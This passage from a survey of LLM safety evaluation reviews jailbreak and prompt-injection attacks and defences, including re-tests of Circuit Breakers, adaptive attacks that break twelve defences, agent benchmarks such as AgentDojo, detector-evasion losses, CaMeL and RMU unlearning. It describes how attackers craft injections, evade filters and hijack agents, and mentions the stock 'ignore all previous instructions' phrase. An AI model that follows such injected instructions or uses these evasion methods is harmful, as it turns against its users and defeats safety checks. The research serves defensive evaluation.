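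Training a model that already refuses well takes an extra step. If the training examples include the harmful request, the model might enter its refusing state and never reach the state that the defence's developers want to disrupt. For Meta's Llama 3, the defence's developers therefore removed the requests and kept only the harmful replies.

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench with nine kinds of attack and with no attack. They also tested Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations. The table gives some of the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B.

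| Attack | Ordinary safety training | Circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Rewording by a second model (PAIR) | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Attacker changes the numbers that encode the input | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

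The model's scores on tests of general ability barely fell. On one conversation benchmark, its score went from 8.05 to 8.00, whereas adversarial training had earlier lowered another model's score from 7.60 to 6.00.

The researchers called the method "highly robust against adversarial attacks" and "attack-agnostic". They reasoned that the internal representation behind a harmful output doesn't depend on the attack that elicits it, so a developer needs to cover the harmful outputs but not every possible prompt. This claim is much broader than a low score on ten tests can show. It rests on the assumption that a limited set of example replies covers the internal states from which a model can produce harmful text.

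Some researchers consider jailbreaks easier to stop than adversarial images because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier has to recognise a cat in some pictures and not in others. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can take many forms, and that a user can split a harmful request into harmless questions. They add that researchers once proposed similar internal checks to detect adversarial images, and that newer attacks defeated them.

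The test was also less independent than the paper's description of the attacks as "unseen" might suggest. The developers chose the method's settings using stored attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, although the training data didn't include the attacks.

### Human testers and a stronger attack on the input

The first public challenge came a month later, when *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) repeated the attack on the numbers that encode the input. A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, and an attacker who controls the model can adjust these directly without finding real words that match them. A few simple changes to the attack raised its success rate to 100%.

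Zou and colleagues had called this attacker unrealistically strong, and an ordinary chatbot user can't carry out such attacks. But they had also presented their low figures for these attacks as evidence of robustness under worst-case assumptions, and the re-test refutes that claim.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested defences against a more realistic attacker in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced testers to talk to four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. The testers couldn't see the models' internal values or write any part of their replies, but they could take as many turns as they liked. Up to three testers tried each request independently, with up to 30 minutes each. Human reviewers checked the successes, and GPT-4o then filtered out any that it did not classify as harmful.

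The testers jailbroke Cygnet on 70.4% of the 240 HarmBench requests. Cygnet's original evaluation had found an attack success rate of zero on nine of its ten tests. Successful conversations took 16.5 minutes on average.

Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on the three defences whose code was public, including the basic version of Circuit Breakers. Even when they counted a request as broken if any of the six worked, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the automated one. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, whereas the automated attacks used only one.

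These differences have several possible causes, and Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the rates. People could try many wordings in half an hour, adjust the model's randomness and build up a request gradually. The study doesn't separate the effect of human skill from that of longer conversations or repeated attempts. Whatever the cause, people with ordinary access got harmful answers to most of the requests, which counts against a claim of general robustness.

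The automated scores did not reliably show which defence was better. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than basic Circuit Breakers did, but the testers broke Cygnet more often.

### Four ways of searching for an attack

Nasr and colleagues put their paper online in October 2025 and later published it at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer-security conference. It covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads divert it from its user's task.

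The team argued that tests of language-model defences had become worse than tests of image defences were a decade earlier. Developers had gone back to static attacks, or ran general-purpose attacks without adapting them to the defence. For each of the twelve defences, the team chose the methods it thought most likely to work. In all of these methods, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the system's responses, and keeps and revises the most promising candidates.

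The gradient method uses the model's internal values to choose which words to replace. The team used it against only one defence because it is still unreliable for text.

In the reinforcement-learning method, a language model without safety training acts as the attacker. It proposes an input, receives the response and a score, and has five rounds to improve. The researchers run 32 such sessions for each case and train the attacking model to produce more inputs like those that scored well. Against the Data Sentinel defence, the attacker failed almost completely at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and improved rapidly.

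The search method keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has Gemini 2.5 Pro write new variants of them, eight at a time. Another model rates the results from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries to the target.

For the human method, the team held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. All 40 challenges were on prompt injection. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded, and shorter attacks earned more points.

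### What happened to the twelve defences

The defences are of four types. Prompting defences add instructions to the model's input. Training defences teach the model to withstand examples of attacks. Filters are separate models that flag suspicious text. Secret-knowledge defences rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

| Defence | Family | What it does | Adaptive attack success |
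|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Marks which text to trust | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Adds an automatically optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Disrupts internal states behind harmful text | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
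| MetaSecAlign | Training | Does the same for more capable agents | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Flags likely injections | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Flags likely injections | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Flags likely injections with fewer false alarms | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Google's commercial filter | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Checks whether input stops a model from repeating a secret | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
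| MELON | Secret knowledge | Runs the agent again without the user's task and compares its actions | 95% |

These tests applied Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters to an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON to one running on Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

The reinforcement-learning attack worked against Circuit Breakers on every HarmBench request and, unlike Schwinn's attack in the earlier re-tests, used ordinary text. RPO was the only other defence in the group designed mainly against jailbreaks. Its developers had optimised its safety prompt against a set of existing attacks, but the gradient and reinforcement-learning attacks each got past it more than 95% of the time.

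Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern in work on images, where adversarial training failed if developers used a fixed set of examples instead of searching for new attacks during training.

Keeping a defence secret may add little protection. The defence MELON repeats the agent's run with a harmless substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time when it was given no information about this check, because it found instructions that happened to work only in the real run. When given full details of the defence, it succeeded 95% of the time.

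### When 1% is a property of the model

Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against both Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. They ran these tests in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle email, travel bookings and similar tasks. The detailed results show that much of the fixed attacks' low success rate was due to the underlying model rather than the defences. Each table cell gives the success rate of the fixed attack, followed by the success rate of the search.

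| Agent's model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

The 1% rate comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, which had a rate of only 5% without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference even to the fixed attack. A developer who tested Spotlighting only on MetaSecAlign and didn't report the 5% rate would have made it look far more effective than it was.

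OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini held up better than the other models. The fixed attack never worked on it, so a static test couldn't have shown whether any defence helped. The search succeeded on 75% of tasks without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting may help. But the researchers ran the search only once per case and noted that results vary a lot between runs. They expected a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

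### People, queries and the cost of a filter

The competition and the automated search had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. For each combination, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Hundreds of people made independent attempts and the search had one run, so this doesn't mean that a typical participant was better than the search. Among the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

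Some defences made individual attempts less likely to work. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But for GPT-5 with little reasoning, the rate was slightly higher with the defence (2.4%) than without it (1.9%). The participants weren't told which systems had a defence, and their skill and effort varied, so these percentages are only a rough measure of how much the defence hindered them.

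A defence is also less useful if it stops the system from doing its ordinary work. The agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its tasks without a defence, but only 39% with PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters. With PromptGuard it completed 72%, but that filter hardly slowed the attack. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more resistant filters would keep their advantage if developers adjusted them to keep false alarms at an acceptable level.

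They still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, but they object to treating one filter, or several together, as proof that a system is robust.

### How far the 2025 result reaches

Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing power that would take. They don't regard a defence as secure if a day's work on rented processors can defeat it. A company that wants to deter casual misuse might reasonably set a lower standard.

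Many of the attacks needed few queries. Against the agents, the median number of queries before the search first succeeded was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. These medians exclude failed searches. A more serious limitation is that the search received feedback from the filters, including their confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. People in the competition succeeded with less information, which partly addresses this concern.

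The success rates for the twelve defences, such as PIGuard's 71% and RPO's 98%, are not comparable. The team followed each defence's original evaluation where it could, so the tests differ in their tasks, underlying models and definitions of success.

The selection also left out an important group of defences, in which an agent makes a complete plan before it reads any outside material, so text it reads later can't add new actions. The researchers excluded these defences because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. They note that such designs suit only some kinds of work and make agents less useful. The study therefore shows that twelve defences of four common kinds failed, but not that every possible defence must fail.

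Several of the researchers, including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on the re-tests of image defences. But Schwinn and the team at Scale AI had broken Circuit Breakers independently, so at least for that defence, the finding doesn't depend on one group's methods.

### Recent models under old and new attacks

By 2026, the best-known ways of disguising harmful requests had almost stopped working on some leading models. Franco put 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, disguising each request in six fixed ways, such as ciphers, encodings and role-play templates. In a second set of attacks, a language model reworded each request persuasively, once and without feedback. In a third, an attacking model explored several rewordings at a time, dropped the weak ones and refined the promising ones. Franco later ran the second and third sets on the newer Fable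 5.1.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A reply counted as harmful only if at least four of the five judges agreed. The first row isn't directly comparable with the third because it counts each disguise as a separate attempt, whereas the third counts a whole search as one. The 80 disguises that succeeded against Opus 4.8 could have worked on at most 80 different requests, or about 1% of the list, which is still far below the 8.52% that the search succeeded on.

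This is progress against attacks that once worked well. But a developer who tested Opus 4.8 only with the six disguises would miss most of the harmful replies that Franco found. On Fable 5.1, a single rewording with no feedback from the model worked almost as often as the full search, so an attack needn't be adaptive to expose a weakness.

The newest of the three models was the least robust by this measure, although Franco used a different attacking model for it, which may explain part of the difference. Fable 5 led in the tree search mostly because it replied less often. It gave no answer to 43.9% of the rewordings and searches combined, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the searches that drew a reply, the attack success rates were 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8.

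Franco tested the models through an API, without the filters and monitoring that a company may add to its products. Those safeguards would lower the rates. Other features of the study make the reported rates too low. For example, the judges saw only replies that an initial scorer had flagged, so they couldn't catch any it had missed. Nobody has checked a large sample of the verdicts by hand.

These results fit the view of Rando and colleagues that newer models may resist typical attacks better than older ones but have improved little in the worst case, since most still produce harmful text when someone finds the right attack. At a 5% success rate, a user with one particular request will usually fail, but an automated attacker with thousands of requests will get hundreds of harmful answers.

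### Authors who report their own failures

Some recent papers on jailbreak detectors state their limits more clearly. A detector typically flags a prompt if the prompt or the model's internal activity looks like an attack. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built one that learns only from safe examples and flags activity unlike them. On Llama 3 8B, it ranks a random unsafe case as more suspicious than a random safe one about 94% of the time.

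When Chen and colleagues added harmless text of kinds that the detector had not seen in training, the figure fell to about 71%, and on three of the other five models the detector did worse than chance. Adjusting it with a small labelled sample, 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, raised the figure to at least 96% on all six models. They say they do not recommend such detectors as stand-alone replacements for systems trained on labelled harmful examples.

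*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks reduced the share of jailbreaks caught by existing detectors to nearly zero. In these attacks, the attacker knows how the detector works and searches for prompts that both produce a harmful answer and avoid an alarm. The detectors also raised false alarms on harmless requests that sounded malicious.

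Another paper, *Beyond AUROC* (2026), tests detectors only on published jailbreaks and states that adaptive attacks are outside its scope. A static test is sound here because the paper is looking for failures. A detector that misses known attacks when its false-alarm rate is kept acceptable has a problem regardless of how it handles adaptive ones, though a detector that catches every known attack may still miss adaptive attacks, which are harder to detect.

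### What developers claim for classifier safeguards

Companies increasingly use separate classifiers to check the requests sent to their models and the models' replies. In the subtitle of a 2025 paper, Anthropic presented one such system, constitutional classifiers, as a defence "against universal jailbreaks across thousands of hours of red teaming". A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many forbidden requests, and red teaming is testing by people who play the attacker.

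That claim is about how much effort one kind of attack takes, and it allows that jailbreaks are possible. A method that someone found in an afternoon and that worked on most forbidden requests would refute it, but a trick that unlocked a single answer would not.

Other developers have made stronger claims. The title of the 2025 paper on MELON calls it a "provable defense" against prompt injection, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in most of their tests. Zou and colleagues described Circuit Breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output, whereas earlier methods had only blocked particular attacks. That claim is false if people can still get harmful output from the model in a 15-minute conversation.

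Claims about effort are easier to defend but harder for outsiders to check. What hours of testing show depends on who the testers were, what they knew about the system and what they were paid to find. Rando and colleagues accept that layered safeguards have clearly protected users, but warn that companies often keep the details secret and change their systems without notice. Researchers therefore can't repeat a test or design an attack for a known target. If a published attack stops working on such a system, outsiders may not know whether the company has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked that one prompt.

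## Prompt-injection benchmarks for AI agents

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, not the attacker as in a jailbreak. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to summarise the day's emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the user's latest security code to an outside address. An agent that follows this instruction gives the attacker access to the user's account.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one stretch of text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that for this reason the problem may never be properly fixed, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026).

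Two months before that warning, a simple filter had reduced the attack success rate on a widely used benchmark to zero. The filter's developers took this mainly as evidence that the benchmarks were too weak, and they got past their own filter with a stronger attack.

### Three benchmarks and three scores

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, wrote 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. They divided these among four simulated settings (office work, Slack messages, travel and banking) and paired every task with every goal in the same setting, which gave 629 test cases. They report three scores:

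- utility without attack, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without any of the attacker's side effects
- attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached

If an agent pays the bill but also sends money to the attacker, the attack has succeeded and the case doesn't count towards utility under attack. A program checks this by inspecting the simulated accounts and mailboxes. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection might hijack it too.

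The utility scores are needed because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of 0%. A weak model can also have a low rate because it fails to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection works. This probably explains why more capable models tended to be easier to attack in the original tests.

Debenedetti and colleagues warned against treating AgentDojo as a fixed test. Their attacks were general-purpose, and they expected other researchers to add attacks designed for particular defences. They doubted, for example, that repeating the user's request after each tool result would stop an attacker who knew about it, and Nasr's team later confirmed that it did not.

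*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions into 1,054 test cases. In one, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The benchmark gives the agent this review and checks only its next one or two actions. An agent running on GPT-4 followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of the cases where it gave a usable response. The rate rose to 47% when the attack included a stock instruction to ignore all previous instructions.

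*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers ten settings, more than 400 tools, and attacks on an agent's memory and standing instructions as well as on the material it reads. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tools. Under the threat model, the attacker can add these tools to the agent's toolkit, for example through a platform that distributes third-party tools. The most effective kind of attack succeeded 84.30% of the time on average.

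### A filter that reached zero

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, placed two filters between an agent and its tools, both of them language models with fixed instructions. The Minimizer removes information the task doesn't require from what the agent sends to a tool. The Sanitizer compares the tool's output with the user's request and rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injected instruction. In the email example, it should pass on the messages but drop the line about the security code.

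The table shows results on AgentDojo with an agent running on GPT-4o.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Injection detector | 41.49% | 21.14% | 7.95% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.53% | 67.25% | 27.82% |
| Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0.00% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0.00% |

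With the Sanitizer, the agent completed fewer tasks when there was no attack but many more when it was attacked. Without an attack, the agent repeatedly did worse on nine tasks. The researchers traced seven of these declines to the agent's mistakes and two to the Sanitizer, which had removed text the tasks required.

The Sanitizer also reduced the attack success rate from 56.09% to zero on τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks to which the researchers had added data-stealing attacks. On InjecAgent, it reduced the rate from 8.30% to 0.30% for plain injections and from 3.80% to zero for injections with the stock phrase.

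On Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 68.75% to 16.33%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to attack tools that do something harmless. The filter can leave in instructions to use these tools because they appear harmless, but the benchmark counts any use of them as a successful attack. This explanation is reasonable, but the paper's abstract claims "perfect security" on all four benchmarks, and its tables show that only for AgentDojo and τ-bench.

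### What was wrong with the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar's team argued that if such a simple filter can get the best possible score, the benchmarks can't show which defences are strong. They traced the problem to weak attacks and to errors in how the benchmarks were built and scored.

In AgentDojo, some injections replace text that the task depends on. One overwrites the items and amounts in a bill the agent is supposed to pay, so no agent can complete the task, even if it ignores the attacker. Some scoring rules are also too strict. When the agent has to send a colleague a summary, the colleague's inbox must contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right summary and a second message fails. After researchers repaired these faults, the undefended agent's utility under one of AgentDojo's attacks rose from 60.87% to 72.19%.

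Agent Security Bench had a more serious flaw. At each step, the agent chooses a few tools from a longer list, and the benchmark then adds the attacker's tools to that selection, even if the agent did not choose them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed this step but left the attacker's tools on the longer list. The attack success rate against undefended GPT-4o fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. Adding the Sanitizer defence to the original benchmark lowered the rate less, to 16.33%.

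The utility score in Agent Security Bench was also easy to inflate. Its tools return the same output whatever the agent enters, and the benchmark checks only whether the agent called the right ones. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model got a perfect score by calling every tool at every step.

InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's task, and its attacks are out of date. A stock phrase added to the attacks nearly doubled their success rate against GPT-4 in 2024 but more than halved it against GPT-4o, possibly because the phrase makes the attack too obvious.

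Forcing tools on an agent made it look more vulnerable than it was, while weak attacks made the defences look stronger than they were. Bhagwatkar's team advised researchers to stop using results from InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and to use a repaired AgentDojo with stronger attacks.

### The same filter under stronger attacks

The team then tested the Sanitizer with a three-stage attack on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They began with one of the benchmark's existing attacks. When that failed, they tried seven templates that disguise an injection as harmless information about a document. When those failed, a language model that knew how the defence worked revised the injection up to ten times based on the defence's responses. They compared the Sanitizer with PromptArmor, another language-model filter, whose developers had reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo.

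| Defence | Existing attack | Added by disguised injections | Added by adaptive attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

According to the paper, the Sanitizer had a notable failure rate only against the adaptive attack, but the disguised injections had already succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A better static list of attacks would therefore have been enough to show that the zero result did not hold generally.

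The 30% may not be the filter's limit, since ten revisions is few compared with the 800 queries that Nasr's team allowed. However, the figure can't be applied to AgentDojo as a whole, because the Slack tasks are unusually easy to attack. In those tasks, the attacker controls much of what the agent reads.

Another group had already found that low scores could depend on the attack. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences. Three detected suspicious text, four changed the agent's input (for instance by marking or paraphrasing outside text), and one trained the model to ignore injections.

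The attacker could change only the outside text but had full access to the models' internal values. The researchers optimised a string of characters to make the agent call the attacker's tool. Against a detector, the string also had to look harmless, so when both models divided text into the same units, they minimised a combined loss:

> α × (loss for hijacking the agent) + (1 − α) × (loss for fooling the detector)

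The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each aim counts. A string that hijacks the agent but triggers the alarm still has a high loss, so the search continues until it finds one that hijacks the agent without triggering the alarm.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. Without any defence, the agent built on Llama 3 8B followed only 9% of ordinary injections, but it followed more than half of the adaptive ones with each of the six defences tested on it. One detector flagged 61% of the ordinary attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive attacks on one agent and 10% of those on the other.

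These results come from 100 InjecAgent cases, two small models and an attacker with more access than most real attackers would have. Nasr's team later broke similar defences on much larger models without such access, which suggests that these conditions do not explain the failures.

### What the first attempt misses

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a benchmark that measures how much an attacker gains by learning from failure. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. About half the scenarios involve indirect injection, and most of the others involve leaks of private data. The attacker remembers earlier attempts and the responses to them, while the target starts afresh each time, as it would if someone kept opening new sessions. Three models played both roles in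 945 contests.

| Target | Broken in the first round | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, ranging from 8.3% to 19.0%, but the same 0% to 1% for the first round. The rates were still rising when the contests ended.

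Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase. In three scenarios where all attackers had 15 tries, those that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and those that couldn't won none.

Part of the gap exists because the researchers revised the scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. The gap might be smaller on other tasks. The targets also only wrote text and did not operate any tools.

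Attack success varied widely between tasks, which the average rates do not show. In a larger follow-up, Opus revealed a secret password in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. When an attacker forged a reviewer's score for a scientific paper, Gemini accepted it in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. Telling the models to trust the original task over later additions reduced successful attacks from 23 of 90 to zero in two scenarios involving false authority, but had no effect on the password leaks.

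Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks unchanged. The attacks worked again 67.2% of the time on the same model, but only 11.8% of the time on a different one. A model can therefore score well on a fixed list of attacks simply because the list was collected by attacking another model.

Cisco found a related gap when it tested 15 commercial models against attacks made directly by a user, which would count as jailbreaks here. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single messages and 24.7% of the time in longer conversations. But three Amazon models did worse on single messages than in longer conversations, so a score on one kind of test can't be scaled to predict the other.

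### Limiting what an agent can do

Filters and training are meant to stop an agent from following an injection. Another approach is to build the agent so that an injection can do little even if the language model follows it. AgentDojo includes a simple version, in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside material. If the task is to summarise emails, the model can keep the tool for reading them and exclude the one for sending them.

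Tool filtering, in which the agent picks the tools it needs before reading untrusted data and can then use only those, reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5% in the original AgentDojo tests. It doesn't help if the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the test cases. It also fails if the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read some of the data.

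CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses separate language models for planning and for reading outside material. The first sees the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The second can't call tools. The system labels data by origin and checks each tool call against a set of policies as the program runs (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

Suppose a user asks the agent to send some meeting notes to the address in Bob's latest email. The program finds the email, extracts the address and sends the notes. A hidden instruction to transfer money has no effect, because the program has no step that transfers money and the model that reads the email can't add one. But the hidden text might make that model return the attacker's address instead of the one Bob gave. The notes then go to the attacker unless a policy blocks the message or requires the user's approval,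 which it can do because the address is labeled as coming from an email.

The protection against added steps doesn't depend on recognising the wording of an attack, so it is stronger evidence than blocking every attack on a fixed list. Like a certificate for an image classifier, it holds only under stated assumptions. The user's request must be trustworthy, the policies must cover the harmful uses of each tool, and the program that enforces them must work correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features of Python, such as errors that can redirect a program, make it hard to guarantee where information flows.

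This design also does not ensure that the agent's answer is right, because an attacker can change the answer without adding a tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues gave the example of a hotel listing with hidden text that makes an agent recommend that hotel.

The loss in utility depends heavily on the tasks. In the firewall study, CaMeL has an attack success rate of 0.00% on AgentDojo but completes only 53.60% of tasks when there is no attack, compared with 83.02% for the undefended agent. These figures come from CaMeL's developers, and Bhagwatkar's team couldn't fully reproduce them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a study of how to protect groups of agents, describes the loss as comparatively modest.

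AgentDyn is a newer benchmark in which an agent may have to follow legitimate instructions in outside material to complete its task. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, ran CaMeL on it with GPT-4o-mini. None of the 560 attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed none of the 60 tasks when there was no attack. Without a defense, the agent completed 27 of the tasks, and 282 of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL did no better with a newer Qwen model. CaMeL makes its plan before the agent reads the outside material, so the plan can't easily include steps that are given only in that material.

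Wang's team was promoting a rival defence, and AgentDyn emphasises the kind of task that suits CaMeL least. Their defence, which they found through an automated search, completed 28 of the 60 tasks and stopped all but 17 of the 560 attacks. When they searched for new attacks, they found 82 that succeeded without disrupting the user's task. They replayed these on four agent set-ups, and 43 worked on all four.

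### Rates for recent models

Developers report prompt-injection tests so differently that their figures are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta reported results on AgentDojo.

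In late 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, for which it runs its own tests on models from different developers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest injection rates, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attackers compromised them within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, respectively, and Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a rate of 64.7%, Fakti.bg reports, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest at 94.3%.

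The best of these rates are low even after repeated attempts, but an attacker can place the same text on a web page that thousands of agents read.

People with more time have found weaknesses in every leading model they tested. In a public contest that Gray Swan designed with government institutes and several AI companies, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026), who works at Gray Swan, reports that at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

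In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou, who led the work on Circuit Breakers, reports a similar result from Gray Swan's tests of 50 agents. The reported attack success rate was 100%, but only about one chat in 25 produced a violation.

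## Removing hazardous knowledge from language models

A language model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge needed to answer them, and a jailbreak can bring that knowledge out. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has the knowledge, or no longer shows it. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that has been removed. In 2024, a new unlearning method reduced accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge almost to the level of random guessing. Later that year, other researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by training the model on ten examples from outside the hazardous topics.

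### The WMDP questions

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that existing protections had gaps. Users can bypass refusal training with jailbreaks. Developers can filter dangerous text out of the training data, but someone may put the information back by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on their own material. A company that runs a model on its own servers could instead apply unlearning as the last step before offering it to the public.

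The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 3,668 four-option questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

The questions are proxies because a public list of facts about building weapons would help people build them. They cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, borders on it or forms part of it. Research on making known pathogens more transmissible, for example, is a step towards designing new viruses. The team excluded every question that an expert flagged as sensitive. They kept 122 of the excluded biology questions as a private check, and one model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

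An unlearning method succeeds on WMDP if accuracy falls to about 25%, the chance level, while scores on tests of general ability hold steady. Li and colleagues cautioned that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They put more trust in low scores, reasoning that a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker.

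### How RMU works

The team published the benchmark together with an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces activations, a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), and passes them to the next layer. RMU scrambles the activations for hazardous text at a fairly early layer, so that later layers can't extract useful information from them.

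The developers first collect text for a forget set and a retain set. The forget set for biology contains the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the one for cybersecurity contains passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The developers do not train the model on the questions themselves. The retain set contains Wikipedia articles, which represent everything the model should still know.

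The developers then freeze the original model, make a copy to train, and choose a layer, such as layer 7 in a small model called Zephyr. They draw a random direction u, a list of numbers with a total length of 1, and keep it fixed. Training adjusts the copy to reduce

> average of ‖h − c·u‖² on the forget set + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on the retain set

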